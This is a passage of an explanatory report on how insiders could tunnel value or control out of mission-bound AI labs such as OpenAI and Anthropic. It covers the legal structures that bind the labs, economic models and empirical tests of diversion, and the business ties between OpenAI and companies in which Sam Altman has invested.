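# How insiders could divert value or control from mission-bound AI labs, and which safeguards have worked elsewhere

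## What tunneling is and how mission-bound AI labs are built

Tunneling is the transfer of an organization's value to the people who control it, at the expense of others with a claim on it. The word comes from the Czech Republic in the 1990s, where people compared stripping companies of their assets to carrying the assets out through a tunnel. Most research on tunneling concerns ordinary companies, where the usual victims are minority shareholders, who own part of a company but have too few votes to direct it.

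OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are mission-bound labs, which means that their legal documents commit them to a public purpose besides profit. People who own no shares therefore have some claim on what the labs do. As a result, insiders (the directors, executives, founders and large investors able to influence decisions) could gain at the expense of more groups than they could at an ordinary company. The opportunity to do so is not evidence that anyone has, and allegations in a lawsuit are not court findings.

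### Definition and limits

*Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) gave the term its standard academic meaning. The paper's definition covers only cases where a controlling shareholder, who usually also helps run the company, takes the company's resources for themselves. It excludes several other ways managers can fail owners: incompetence, giving executive jobs to relatives, investing too much or too little, and fighting off a takeover that would have raised the company's value.

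These exclusions matter for AI labs because they spend enough to invite suspicion. OpenAI had committed to an estimated $1 trillion of computing infrastructure by the time it reorganized in 2025, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those commitments would not be tunneling merely because they turned out to be a ruinous bet, but they would be if an insider were on the other side of the contracts and got better terms than a stranger would have.

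Company law makes a similar distinction between incompetence and tunneling. Incompetence falls under directors' duty of care, which is roughly a duty to act as a prudent person would, and courts usually give directors the benefit of the doubt on it. Tunneling falls under their duty of loyalty, which covers conflicts of interest and forbids insiders to profit at the expense of the company or its shareholders. The distinction matters in practice in common-law countries such as the United States, because a conflict of interest can by itself lead a judge to examine whether the deal was fair.

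Elsewhere, a good deal of tunneling is legal, and Johnson and colleagues focused on court cases in which judges allowed it. In one case, the Peronnet family controlled a French company, SARL Peronnet, and set up a second company owned only by family members. The second company bought land, borrowed money to build a warehouse, leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet and repaid the loan out of the rent. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the chance to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet. The court ruled for the family because sales had grown and the lease had a legitimate business purpose. It did not consider whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues thought a British or American court would have been very suspicious unless the family had an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors. A similar arrangement would be plausible at an AI company today,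 with a data center instead of a warehouse.

The narrow definition is limiting for this report because it requires a controlling shareholder. *Law and tunneling*, a study of American public companies by Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, widened it to include transfers to managers who do not control the firm, such as executive pay above the market rate. The wider definition suits AI labs better, since power in them does not always match ownership. After OpenAI's reorganization, Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than OpenAI's nonprofit, but the nonprofit appoints the board.

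### What insiders can take

Atanasov and colleagues sort tunneling into three types, and compare the firm to a grove of apple trees that grow better together than apart.

In cash flow tunneling, an insider takes part of a company's current cash flow but leaves its productive assets in place, so the insider can do it again the next year. Johnson and colleagues describe another case in which two minority shareholders of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker, alleged something of this kind. They claimed that Marcilli's Swiss parent made it export only through the parent, which then kept too high a markup. The court declined to appoint an investigator, reasoning that the parent's conduct fitted a policy for the group as a whole.

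In asset tunneling, insiders take a company's income-producing assets without paying full value for them. For example, a company that sells a valuable patent to its chief executive's private firm for half of what it would fetch elsewhere permanently loses the income from that patent. The loss can also be larger than the price gap, because the company's remaining assets may be less productive without the patent.

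Equity tunneling shifts ownership of a company from minority shareholders to insiders while leaving the company's assets in place. Volkswagen, which owned 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 Deutschmarks a share, a price based on Volkswagen's own valuation. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 Deutschmarks a share for a much larger block. Germany's highest court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint because, in its view, a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty. Issuing new shares cheaply to insiders has a similar effect, because it shrinks everyone else's fraction of the company. Atanasov and colleagues point out that equity tunneling often does not show up in a firm's financial statements.

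Insiders can also put resources into a weak organization to keep it alive, which is called propping. Propping is easy to confuse with tunneling because one transaction can be both. When a healthy company invests in a troubled affiliate, the investment helps the affiliate's shareholders but may drain assets from the healthy company's shareholders.

All three types of tunneling end in money, but insiders at a mission-bound lab could also take control. In an ordinary company, control is valuable largely because it leads to money. In a lab with a public mission, the power to appoint directors, halt the release of a model or amend the charter also helps protect the mission, and an insider could acquire that power without taking any profits. Neither group of researchers counts this as tunneling, so extending their idea to control needs some care. A shift of control toward founders may hurt the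 mission or may shield it from impatient investors, and there is no market price for judging a diverted vote as there is for a diverted patent.

### The legal forms

Four legal devices do most of the work of binding OpenAI and Anthropic to their missions, and they bind in rather different ways.

The oldest structure is the nonprofit. A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit out to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) and used it to explain why nonprofits exist. Donors cannot easily check what becomes of their money, and customers cannot always judge the quality of a service such as a nursing home. Both have more reason to trust an organization whose managers cannot keep the money they save by doing the job badly. The constraint still permits reasonable salaries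 and purchases at fair prices, so an insider who wanted to get around it would use pay and contracts, where cash flow and asset tunneling already happen.

A capped-profit company loosens the constraint by letting investors receive up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI adopted this form in 2019 with a maximum return of 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. Everything above the cap goes to a nonprofit, so the nonprofit's claim pays nothing unless the company succeeds on an extraordinary scale.

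A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose and no ceiling on returns. Anthropic described its duties as a Delaware PBC in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Delaware law requires it to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its specific purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

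It is doubtful how much PBC status binds anyone. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of its governance, that the status gives directors legal latitude to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. PBC status may also weaken protections for investors. Johnson and colleagues observed that shareholders are less likely to obtain a remedy when courts consider other stakeholders in judging conflicts of interest, because an insider can then defend a self-serving deal as good for someone else. They were writing mainly about continental Europe, and a Delaware court would not necessarily accept such a defense from a director with a personal stake in a deal.

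Anthropic addressed the accountability problem with the fourth device, a trust that elects directors. Most trusts benefit particular people, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a goal, in this case the company's own. It holds a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits but gives it the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they have no personal financial stake in the company. The company chose the first five, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company.

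*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains who can hold the trustees to their purpose. The three lawyers helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The trust agreement authorizes enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but not by members of the public. As "a kind of failsafe," in the lawyers' words, the 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

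### OpenAI and Anthropic by date

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the common good. In 2019 it added a capped-profit arm so that it could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board controlling both. In November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned, and almost all of the board's members were later replaced.

In 2024 Altman proposed to separate the company from the nonprofit, which would have given up control in exchange for a large block of shares. OpenAI dropped the separation in May 2025. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* describes the revised plan, under which the capped-profit arm would still become a PBC but the nonprofit would keep control and also receive shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices oversee charities in those states, negotiated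 over the terms. OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025, removing the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft held 27%.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to undo the conversion. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had filed too late and the judge dismissed the case, so it did not settle whether the conversion had wronged anyone. The next month OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while".

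OpenAI has postponed its IPO. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year and told an interviewer that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a narrower window, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, wrote on December 4 only that the company plans to go public "sometime in 2027". OpenAI is still private, and its full financial results are not public.

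Former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware PBC. Its first investment documents from that year include an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The company reworked the design over the next two years and announced the trust in 2023, with a schedule for the trustees' share of board seats to grow from one in five to a majority.

On June 1, 2026, a week before OpenAI, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The public version followed on October 26 and added a single share that gives the seven co-founders' jointly owned company 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not in the election of the trust's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.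 Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised $81 billion, the largest IPO to date, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

### Who stands in the minority shareholder's place

In the European cases, it was easy to tell who gained and who lost, because value moved from minority shareholders to whoever controlled the company. At a mission-bound lab, at least three groups could lose.

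Outside investors most closely resemble the classic victims of tunneling. Someone who buys Anthropic's listed stock gets one vote per share, while a founders' bloc holds just over half of the votes on most questions. Another class of stock, held mainly by Anthropic's strategic business partners, has almost no votes. Like the plaintiffs in the old cases, these investors still have a financial claim and the standing to go to court. They also have a daily market price, which many of those plaintiffs lacked. Some outside investors, however, may also be insiders. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and was also entitled to 20% of its revenue. Microsoft loses as a shareholder when value is diverted from OpenAI, but it gains as a contractual partner from any term that is generous to Microsoft. This doesn't make the terms unfair, but it does mean that investors don't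 all have the same interests.

The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual case because it owns only 26% of the company but controls it through its power to appoint and remove directors. The foundation could lose value if the people who act for it have reasons to favor someone else, whereas in textbook tunneling the controller is the one taking value. Its directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people may be on both sides of a deal between the two. Axios judged in May 2025 that the nonprofit's board, whose membership had turned over, was "much more tightly under [Altman's] control". No court or regulator has made such a finding in the cases described here. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, and its trust has no financial stake in the company, so the trustees could lose power to insiders but not profits.

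The public is the group that both missions name, and it is the worst placed of the three. It holds no shares in either lab, has no vote, and sees no price that would reveal a loss. The small shareholder in the Audi case knew what he had lost because he had received 145 and the bank had received 220. If a lab's insiders weakened its safety work to bring a product out sooner, the public would have no such figures to compare. Anthropic's listing does not help much, since the share price measures what investors expect to receive. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 explanation that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, whereas the general public has no contract with the company and so no way to charge for the harms it bears or to pay for the benefits. The public has to rely on others to act for it, chiefly the foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees and the state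 attorneys general.

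## Why insiders divert value and how researchers detect it

An insider who diverts a dollar from a company gains the dollar but loses the part of it they would have received as a dividend, and also bears the trouble and risk of taking it. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2002) describes this trade-off in a short mathematical model. Some of the best-known attempts to detect tunneling rely on the same idea, that people take more from companies in which they own less.

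### The diversion model

Suppose one insider fully controls a company and owns a fraction *a* of its shares. Before the company pays out its profits, the insider diverts a fraction *s* of them, perhaps through an inflated salary or a cheap sale of assets to a private firm. The insider then collects a share *a* of whatever is left. Diversion has a cost, because it can require intermediary companies and legal risks, and *c*(*s*) stands for that cost as a fraction of profits. The insider chooses *s* to make this sum as large as possible:

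*a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − *c*(*s*)

The insider keeps going until diverting a little more costs as much as it brings in. An extra diverted dollar brings in one dollar minus the *a* dollars of lost dividends, so the insider stops where

*c*′(*s*) = 1 − *a*

Here *c*′(*s*) is the extra cost of diverting slightly more. Calculating *s* requires a specific cost function. La Porta and colleagues work through the example *c*(*s*) = *ks*²/2, where a higher *k* means that the law protects shareholders better. The extra cost is then *ks*, so *s* = (1 − *a*)/*k*.

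The table uses *k* = 5, an illustrative value that does not come from data. The last column shows what happens if protection doubles. Every figure after the first column is a percentage of the company's profits.

| Insider's share of profits | Diverted (*k* = 5) | Loss to other owners | Insider's net gain | Diverted (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 16.2% | 8.1% | 9% |
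| 0% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

With this cost function, the insider's net gain is always half of what the other owners lose. The other half covers the cost of diversion, so tunneling destroys value as well as moving it.

The bottom row describes a leader who holds no equity, such as Altman at OpenAI. In the model, this leader diverts the most, because someone without shares loses nothing as an owner when money leaves the company through a side deal. Holding no shares does remove one motive for self-enrichment, since the leader gains nothing from pushing up the share price at the expense of the mission. Moving from no shares to 10% of the company lowers diversion only from 20% to 18%, whereas doubling *k* lowers it to 10%. To get the same reduction from ownership alone, the leader would have to own half the company.

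Everyone who runs a nonprofit is in the bottom row, because the nondistribution constraint forbids them any share of the surplus. The constraint can therefore reassure donors only if it also makes diversion difficult (a high *k*). Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position. Their lack of a financial stake removes one conflict of interest, but it also means that they would lose nothing as owners if value left the company. Their best protection against temptation may be that they elect directors but do not negotiate the company's contracts.

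### What the model leaves out

The model has one all-powerful insider who cares only about money and makes one decision. A real leader may also care about the mission. A simple way to include this is to have the leader value each dollar left in the lab at *m* dollars for the good it will do there. The formula becomes *s* = (1 − *a* − *m*)/*k*, so belief in the mission has the same effect as owning shares. With no equity, *k* = 5 and *m* = 0.5, diversion falls from 20% to 10%. But a leader who thinks that another of their companies would serve humanity just as well may feel that nothing is lost when a dollar moves there, in which case sincere belief does not protect the lab.

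Reputation and the risk of dismissal both discourage diversion, but their effect depends on how long the leader expects to stay. Someone who expects to be out by next month has much less to lose from a scandal than someone who hopes to run the lab for another decade. The model also assumes that the cost of diversion is proportional to profits, so the insider diverts the same percentage from a small company as from a huge one. That assumption is doubtful, because diverting 8% of a $10 billion profit would probably attract more scrutiny than diverting 8% of $10 million.

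Secrecy matters too. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control*, an account of research by one of the school's professors, points out that insiders can exploit company resources only when their actions are difficult or impossible to prove in court. An AI lab has many assets that outsiders would struggle to value, such as an unreleased model or unpublished research results. A lab could therefore have a low *k* even in a country with strict laws. La Porta and colleagues add that secrecy gives insiders a reason not to share control, since each additional person with power would also know what they are hiding.

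### The control wedge

Insiders often have much more control over a company than their share of its profits would suggest, and the difference is called the control wedge. Suppose a family owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. The family receives a quarter of B's profits but is usually counted as controlling half of B's votes, so the wedge is 25 percentage points. Economists call such a chain of companies a pyramid. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) traced the ultimate owners of large corporations in 27 wealthy economies and found that controlling shareholders typically had far more power than their financial stakes would give them, mainly because of pyramids and their own roles in management.

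The 2002 paper tested the model on 539 large companies from the same 27 economies, each with a shareholder who controlled more than 10% of the votes. If outside investors expect diversion, they should pay less for shares. The researchers therefore compared companies by Tobin's q, which is roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them. The sample's median q was about 1.27.

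Legal protection had the clearer association with value. Companies in common-law countries, which generally protect minority shareholders better, had a q about 0.28 higher than companies in civil-law countries, after adjusting for sales growth and the controlling shareholder's stake. Ownership mattered much less. When the controlling shareholder's claim on profits rose from 20% to 30%, q rose by only about 0.03 in civil-law countries and 0.02 in common-law countries. La Porta and colleagues called this effect small. The effect fits the table's lesson, but a correlation with share values is only indirect evidence of diversion.

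The wedge between controlling shareholders' share of the votes and their share of the profits had no significant effect when added to the analysis. This isn't very reassuring for AI labs, because most of the wedges in the sample were small. On average, controlling shareholders had 39% of the votes and 29% of the profits. The average wedge was 1 percentage point in the United States and 37 points in the Netherlands, the highest of any country.

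The wedge is larger at the AI labs. Anthropic's trust has power over the board but no claim on profits, and the founders' special share adds a great deal to their control and almost nothing to their financial stake. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do not personally own any of its 26% stake, so their own wedge is larger than the foundation's. These wedges exist to keep profit-seekers from running the labs, but the model implies that people who control a company without sharing its losses need some other restraint.

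### Tracing profits through Indian business groups

Insiders hide diversion, so Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked for its effects on company accounts. They studied Indian business groups, in which one family typically controls several separately listed companies but has a large financial stake in only a few.

Suppose the family owns a small part of company L and a large part of company H, and good conditions in L's industry should raise L's profits by 100 rupees. If the family moves some of that money to H, L will report a gain of less than 100 rupees, and H will report a gain even though nothing has changed in its industry. When H's industry does well, the family has no reason to move money to L. This one-way flow distinguishes tunneling from mutual support, in which money would go to whichever company needed it.

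The researchers used about 18,500 yearly company records from 1989 to 1999. They predicted each company's profit by multiplying its assets by the average return of the other companies in its industry, then measured how closely reported profits followed the prediction. For each rupee of predicted gain, companies outside business groups reported about 1.05 rupees. Group companies reported about 0.30 rupees less, and the shortfall was largest where the directors owned few shares.

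Some of the missing money seemed to turn up at other companies in the same group. A typical company gained 0.011 rupees for each rupee of predicted profit at the others in its group. With about 15 companies in a group, the researchers calculated that these gains added up to roughly 61% of the missing money. The gains followed good years only at companies where directors held below-median stakes. The evidence that the money went to the companies where directors owned the most was weaker. Those companies gained 0.020 rupees per rupee, against 0.012 for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

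Bertrand and colleagues also tried to find out how the money moved. They defined operating profit as sales minus raw materials, energy and wages, and found no sign of tunneling in it. This was evidence against the Marcilli method of buying a company's goods too cheaply. The shortfall was in everything else that affects profit, including interest, bad debts and one-off items.

### The challenge to the Indian results

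Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, reexamined the same database and concluded that the apparent diversion by group companies was not real. Among other things, they objected that during the period of the original study, the database had removed the past records of companies that later failed or stopped reporting. The restored and expanded database gave them more than 47,000 records for the same years.

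Siegel and Choudhury also objected to the original statistics. The same company appeared in the data up to 11 times, and large companies' profits varied by far larger amounts than small companies' did. Treating these records as independent and equally variable makes an estimate look more precise than it is. When they corrected for both problems, the difference between group companies and others was no longer statistically significant.

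Their third argument was that group companies do different work. As a share of sales, these companies paid about two-thirds more excise tax, a tax on manufactured goods, than companies outside groups, which suggested that they did more manufacturing. Companies outside groups more often resold finished products. When demand rises, a reseller can just sell more, but a manufacturer also has to run its machines harder, repair them and advertise. A group company could therefore report a smaller rise in profit even if nobody took anything.

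To illustrate, they compared two coal companies in West Bengal that had fairly similar sales in 2002 and 2003. Gujarat NRE Coke, which belonged to no group, earned profits of 17% of sales in those years, while Himadri Chemicals, a group company, earned 4% or 5%. Under the original method, the gap would have counted as a sign of tunneling. But Gujarat made only one kind of coke, while Himadri made a range of chemical products and spent 5% to 7% of its sales on power and fuel, compared with 1% or less at Gujarat.

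The missing companies and the overstated precision are serious problems, and the 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much Indian business groups divert. The argument about different kinds of work is less decisive. Siegel and Choudhury rely heavily on energy costs, but Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted energy from operating profit, where group companies showed no shortfall. Advertising, repairs and bad debts could still explain the gap, because they would all have fallen into the "everything else" category. Siegel and Choudhury also did not find profits spreading from one group company to another. That probably does more damage to the tunneling explanation, since higher costs had never accounted for that pattern.

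Even so, a difference could exist without being statistically significant. Siegel and Choudhury accept that a "nontrivial minority" of Indian companies expropriate investors, and that groups could in principle manipulate operating costs to hide it. They prefer the innocent explanation because it is simpler.

The dispute matters when examining a lab's accounts because a lab that trains frontier models and a company that resells access to them would respond very differently to a surge in demand. Lower profits at the lab would not show that its leaders had taken the difference.

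### What share prices reveal

Researchers also study how investors react when a company announces a deal with its own insiders. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2004), in *Tunneling, Propping and Expropriation*, examined 328 filings from 1998 to 2000 about "connected transactions", the Hong Kong term for such deals. They measured excess returns, the change in share price beyond what would normally be expected over the same period.

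Average losses around the announcement ranged from 2.5%, for companies that made cash payments to directors, to 5.9%, for companies that sold equity stakes to their controlling shareholders. Shares kept falling over the next year. Companies that bought assets from major shareholders lost another 7.2%, and those that sold assets to them lost another 21.9%. This later decline suggests that investors did not immediately see how bad the deals were.

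A share price can also fall because a deal reveals other bad news, such as a shortage of cash. *Tunneling, propping, and expropriation*, the version of the study published in 2006, partly addresses this problem by comparing connected transactions with similar deals between unrelated parties. Returns were significantly lower when the other party was an insider. This comparison is better evidence than the losses alone, although companies that choose to deal with insiders may still differ from those that don't.

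One result from Hong Kong conflicts with the diversion model, which predicts that a larger stake discourages diversion. Returns were worse at companies where the controlling shareholder owned more. La Porta and colleagues had already suggested a possible reason. Larger owners usually have more votes as well as a larger claim on profits, so their extra power to take money may outweigh their weaker motive to do so. Giving a lab's leader a large block of ordinary shares may therefore not be enough to solve the lab's problems.

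Researchers disagree about whether investors anticipate harmful deals. The 2004 study found only limited evidence that investors paid less for companies that later made them. Lei and Song (2011), in *Connected transactions and firm value*, studied Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong and found significantly lower valuations at those that made potentially harmful deals. They also found lower returns around deals that were exempt from some disclosure rules, as one would expect if secrecy makes diversion easier.

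### What buyers pay for control

The price of a controlling block of shares reflects both a portion of the company's future profits and whatever the buyer expects to gain from being in charge. The market price of ordinary shares reflects only the profits. If ordinary shares trade at $10 and a controlling block sells for $12 a share, the extra $2 is an estimate of what control is worth to the buyer, which economists call the private benefits of control.

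Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's equity on average, but the figure ranged from −4% to 65% across countries. A negative value means buyers paid less for the block than the market price of its shares, perhaps because a large block is hard to resell.

Private benefits were lower in countries with strong shareholder laws, good enforcement, high newspaper readership, strong competition between companies and high tax compliance. When Dyck and Zingales considered these factors together, newspaper readership and tax compliance seemed to matter most. This makes some sense, since newspapers can damage reputations and tax authorities have their own reasons to look for hidden profits. Leading AI labs get plenty of press attention, but reporters cannot expose a transaction that nobody outside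 the company knows about.

In *International private benefits of control*, Nguyen and Liu (2011) repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2007 and found that the value of control had fallen significantly over time, though investor protection still affected it.

The 14% figure covers more than stolen money, because a buyer may also pay for status, political influence or power over other people, none of which has to cost the other shareholders anything. These benefits could be unusually large at an AI lab, where control includes a say over what may be a very powerful technology. Someone could pay a great deal just to run the lab and never divert money from it.

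### When insider deals are harmless or helpful

Some related-party transactions benefit the company rather than tunnel value out of it. An insider may understand a company well enough to lend to it when a bank would not, or may own the only supplier that can deliver on time. Bertrand and colleagues tested whether business groups tunneled, not whether they were harmful overall, and acknowledged that groups could reduce the cost of doing business and give their members a good reputation. The losses in Hong Kong were averages, so some individual deals may have been fair or even generous.

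Some insiders put their own money into troubled companies. Lee Kun Hee, chairman of Samsung Electronics, donated some of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was close to bankruptcy in 1999. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunnelling*, use this example to ask why anyone who could loot a company would rescue it.

They answer that a surviving company is worth something to the insider. In their model, the company must make a regular debt payment and closes if it cannot. In good times, the insider routinely takes some of the company's money. If returns are moderately bad, the insider takes less or even contributes money, because closure would end both the legitimate profits and future opportunities to steal. If returns are very bad, the company is not worth saving, and the same insider takes as much as possible.

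Friedman and colleagues looked for propping in the stock prices of companies in five Asian countries during the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. They expected more propping in pyramids, where insiders could easily move money between companies. Share prices fell more at companies with more debt, but this association was only about half as strong among pyramid companies, perhaps because investors expected someone to rescue them. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the researchers did not observe the rescues and assumed that companies prone to tunneling were also prone to propping. Pyramid companies might have coped better with debt for other reasons, such as easier access to loans. Their shares also did worse than those of other companies once the analysis took account of debt.

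*Tunneling and propping up* (Cheung, Jing and colleagues) found both practices in deals from 2001 and 2002 between Chinese listed companies and their controlling shareholders. Minority shareholders sometimes gained, but there seemed to be more tunneling than propping up.

Johnson and colleagues describe a Belgian case in which a single share purchase may have been both propping and tunneling. Minority shareholders of Barro alleged that its French parent, Flambo, had withdrawn money without repaying it, diverted a contract and made Barro buy all of Flambo's new shares. The court accepted in principle that a subsidiary could support its parent if the subsidiary was not in danger of bankruptcy. It required judicial review of further transfers but ordered no compensation for earlier ones.

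At a mission-bound lab, an insider's past generosity is weak evidence that a current deal is fair. A founder who lent money on easy terms during a difficult year may have wanted to help, to preserve a valuable position, or both. The terms of the current deal are a better guide, especially whether an unrelated company would have accepted them.

### Which tests would work on an AI lab

The Indian method needs hundreds of companies with published accounts, known owners and comparable businesses. There are only a few frontier AI labs, and OpenAI does not publish full financial results. Researchers might still be able to track payments between a lab and a company owned by one of its leaders, and check whether they rise when the lab has a good year. Such a pattern would be a reason to look at the contracts, but the Indian dispute shows how easily an ordinary difference between businesses can resemble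 diversion.

Researchers could now apply the Hong Kong method to Anthropic, which has a daily share price, by measuring how the price moves when the company announces a deal with an insider. But the original study averaged hundreds of filings, and a single company may provide only a handful. A loss of 2.5% would be hard to distinguish from the normal movements of a volatile stock. OpenAI would need to go public before researchers could test it the same way.

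The results could also point in the wrong direction, because a change that shifts value from the mission to shareholders should raise the share price. If a lab quietly abandoned an expensive safety program, its shares might rise, and a researcher using the standard method would conclude that nobody had lost anything.

Control premiums are even less useful here. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust is supposed to sell its power to the highest bidder, so there may never be a sale to study. Economists sometimes compare the prices of shares with different voting rights instead. But the founders' majority at Anthropic leaves an ordinary voting share with little real power, so a small premium for its vote would not mean that control of the company was worth little.

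Checking individual deals is more practical because an independent valuer can compare a lease with the rent on similar buildings, or a computing contract with what other suppliers charge, without valuing the whole lab. This would work at both OpenAI and Anthropic if the valuer had access to the documents. The comparison is harder when the lab sells something unique, such as early access to a model that no competitor can match.

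A method that relies on market prices fails altogether when an insider gains the power to overrule a trustee or approve the release of a risky model, because that power has no market price. An outsider could compare the lab's decisions with its published commitments, but judging how much those decisions had harmed the mission would require an opinion about the risks, and well-informed people disagree about them.

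## Deals between a lab and companies its leaders own

A lab leader who owns part of another company can profit when the lab does business with it, even if the leader owns none of the lab. The other company might sell electricity, computer chips or data. Technology founders often invest in one another's start-ups, so these related-party transactions are hard to avoid, and many may be fair.

### How a deal moves value

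The leader usually owns a stake in the outside company before anyone proposes that the lab buy from it or invest in it, and may have acquired that stake years before the lab had any use for what the company sells. The proposal matters even if the leader has no part in what follows, because the lab's staff start spending their time on this company instead of its competitors.

Next, the two sides agree on a price. If the lab is buying something widely available, such as electricity from an existing power plant, an inflated price is fairly easy to spot. Shares in a company that hasn't sold anything yet are much harder to value. The lab's board or one of its committees then approves the terms, ideally without the leader in the room, and the lab pays.

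Any overpayment ends up in the outside company. The leader gains in proportion to their share of that company and loses in proportion to their share of the lab. If the leader owns a fraction *b* of the outside company and a fraction *a* of the lab, and the lab overpays by *L* dollars, the leader's net gain is

(*b* − *a*) × *L*

Someone who owns 30% of the supplier and 5% of the lab makes 25 cents on every dollar the lab overpays. If the stakes were reversed, the same person would lose 25 cents and have good reason to bargain hard. Unlike the diversion model, the formula leaves out the consequences of getting caught. For a leader with no equity in the lab, *a* is zero, so any stake in the supplier makes overpaying profitable.

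A deal can also enrich a leader who owns part of the supplier even when the lab pays a fair price. Other investors may pay more for a start-up's shares once it has a famous customer, because they take this as a sign that its product works or expect large orders to follow. The lab doesn't necessarily lose anything, but it would be worse off if it had passed over a better supplier, or if it could have obtained some of the start-up's shares in return for its business and didn't ask.

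### What Altman and Brockman own

Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI in the fall of 2026. In an interview recorded on September 11 and published on October 5, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He called going without equity a mistake, said it had, weirdly, destroyed trust, and wished he had just taken the stock.

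Altman holds no shares in OpenAI, so, as the diversion model implies, he has less to lose from a deal that is bad for the company. A group of Republican state attorneys general made this argument when they asked the federal securities regulator to look into his investments. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* quotes their letter as saying his finances had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". The letter also alleged that he had a history of self-dealing.

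Financial disclosures at the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Most of this was in Helion Energy, a start-up in Washington state that is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million of the $500 million it raised in 2021.

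Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also asked about OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe and the chip start-up Cerebras. Altman has a financial interest in both. He also had a significant stake in Reddit while negotiating a $200 million data deal between the discussion site and OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025 he approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office has invested, about working with OpenAI on data centers in space.

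Figures for some of the other stakes come from a much less reliable source, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal and The Information. Its headline describes OpenAI as Altman's private cash machine. According to the article, at least ten companies in which Altman had invested heavily had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. It reports that his stake in Retro Biosciences, a company working on aging, was worth $258 million in December 2025, and that OpenAI began a partnership with Retro soon after he invested. It also reports that his Cerebras shares had risen more than sixfold in about half a year, after OpenAI agreed to buy the company's chips.

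The Cerebras figure is weak evidence of tunneling. Altman had been an investor for nearly a decade, and Cerebras went public during the same period, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with OpenAI. Even if the contract caused all of it, OpenAI may have paid a fair price for chips it badly needed.

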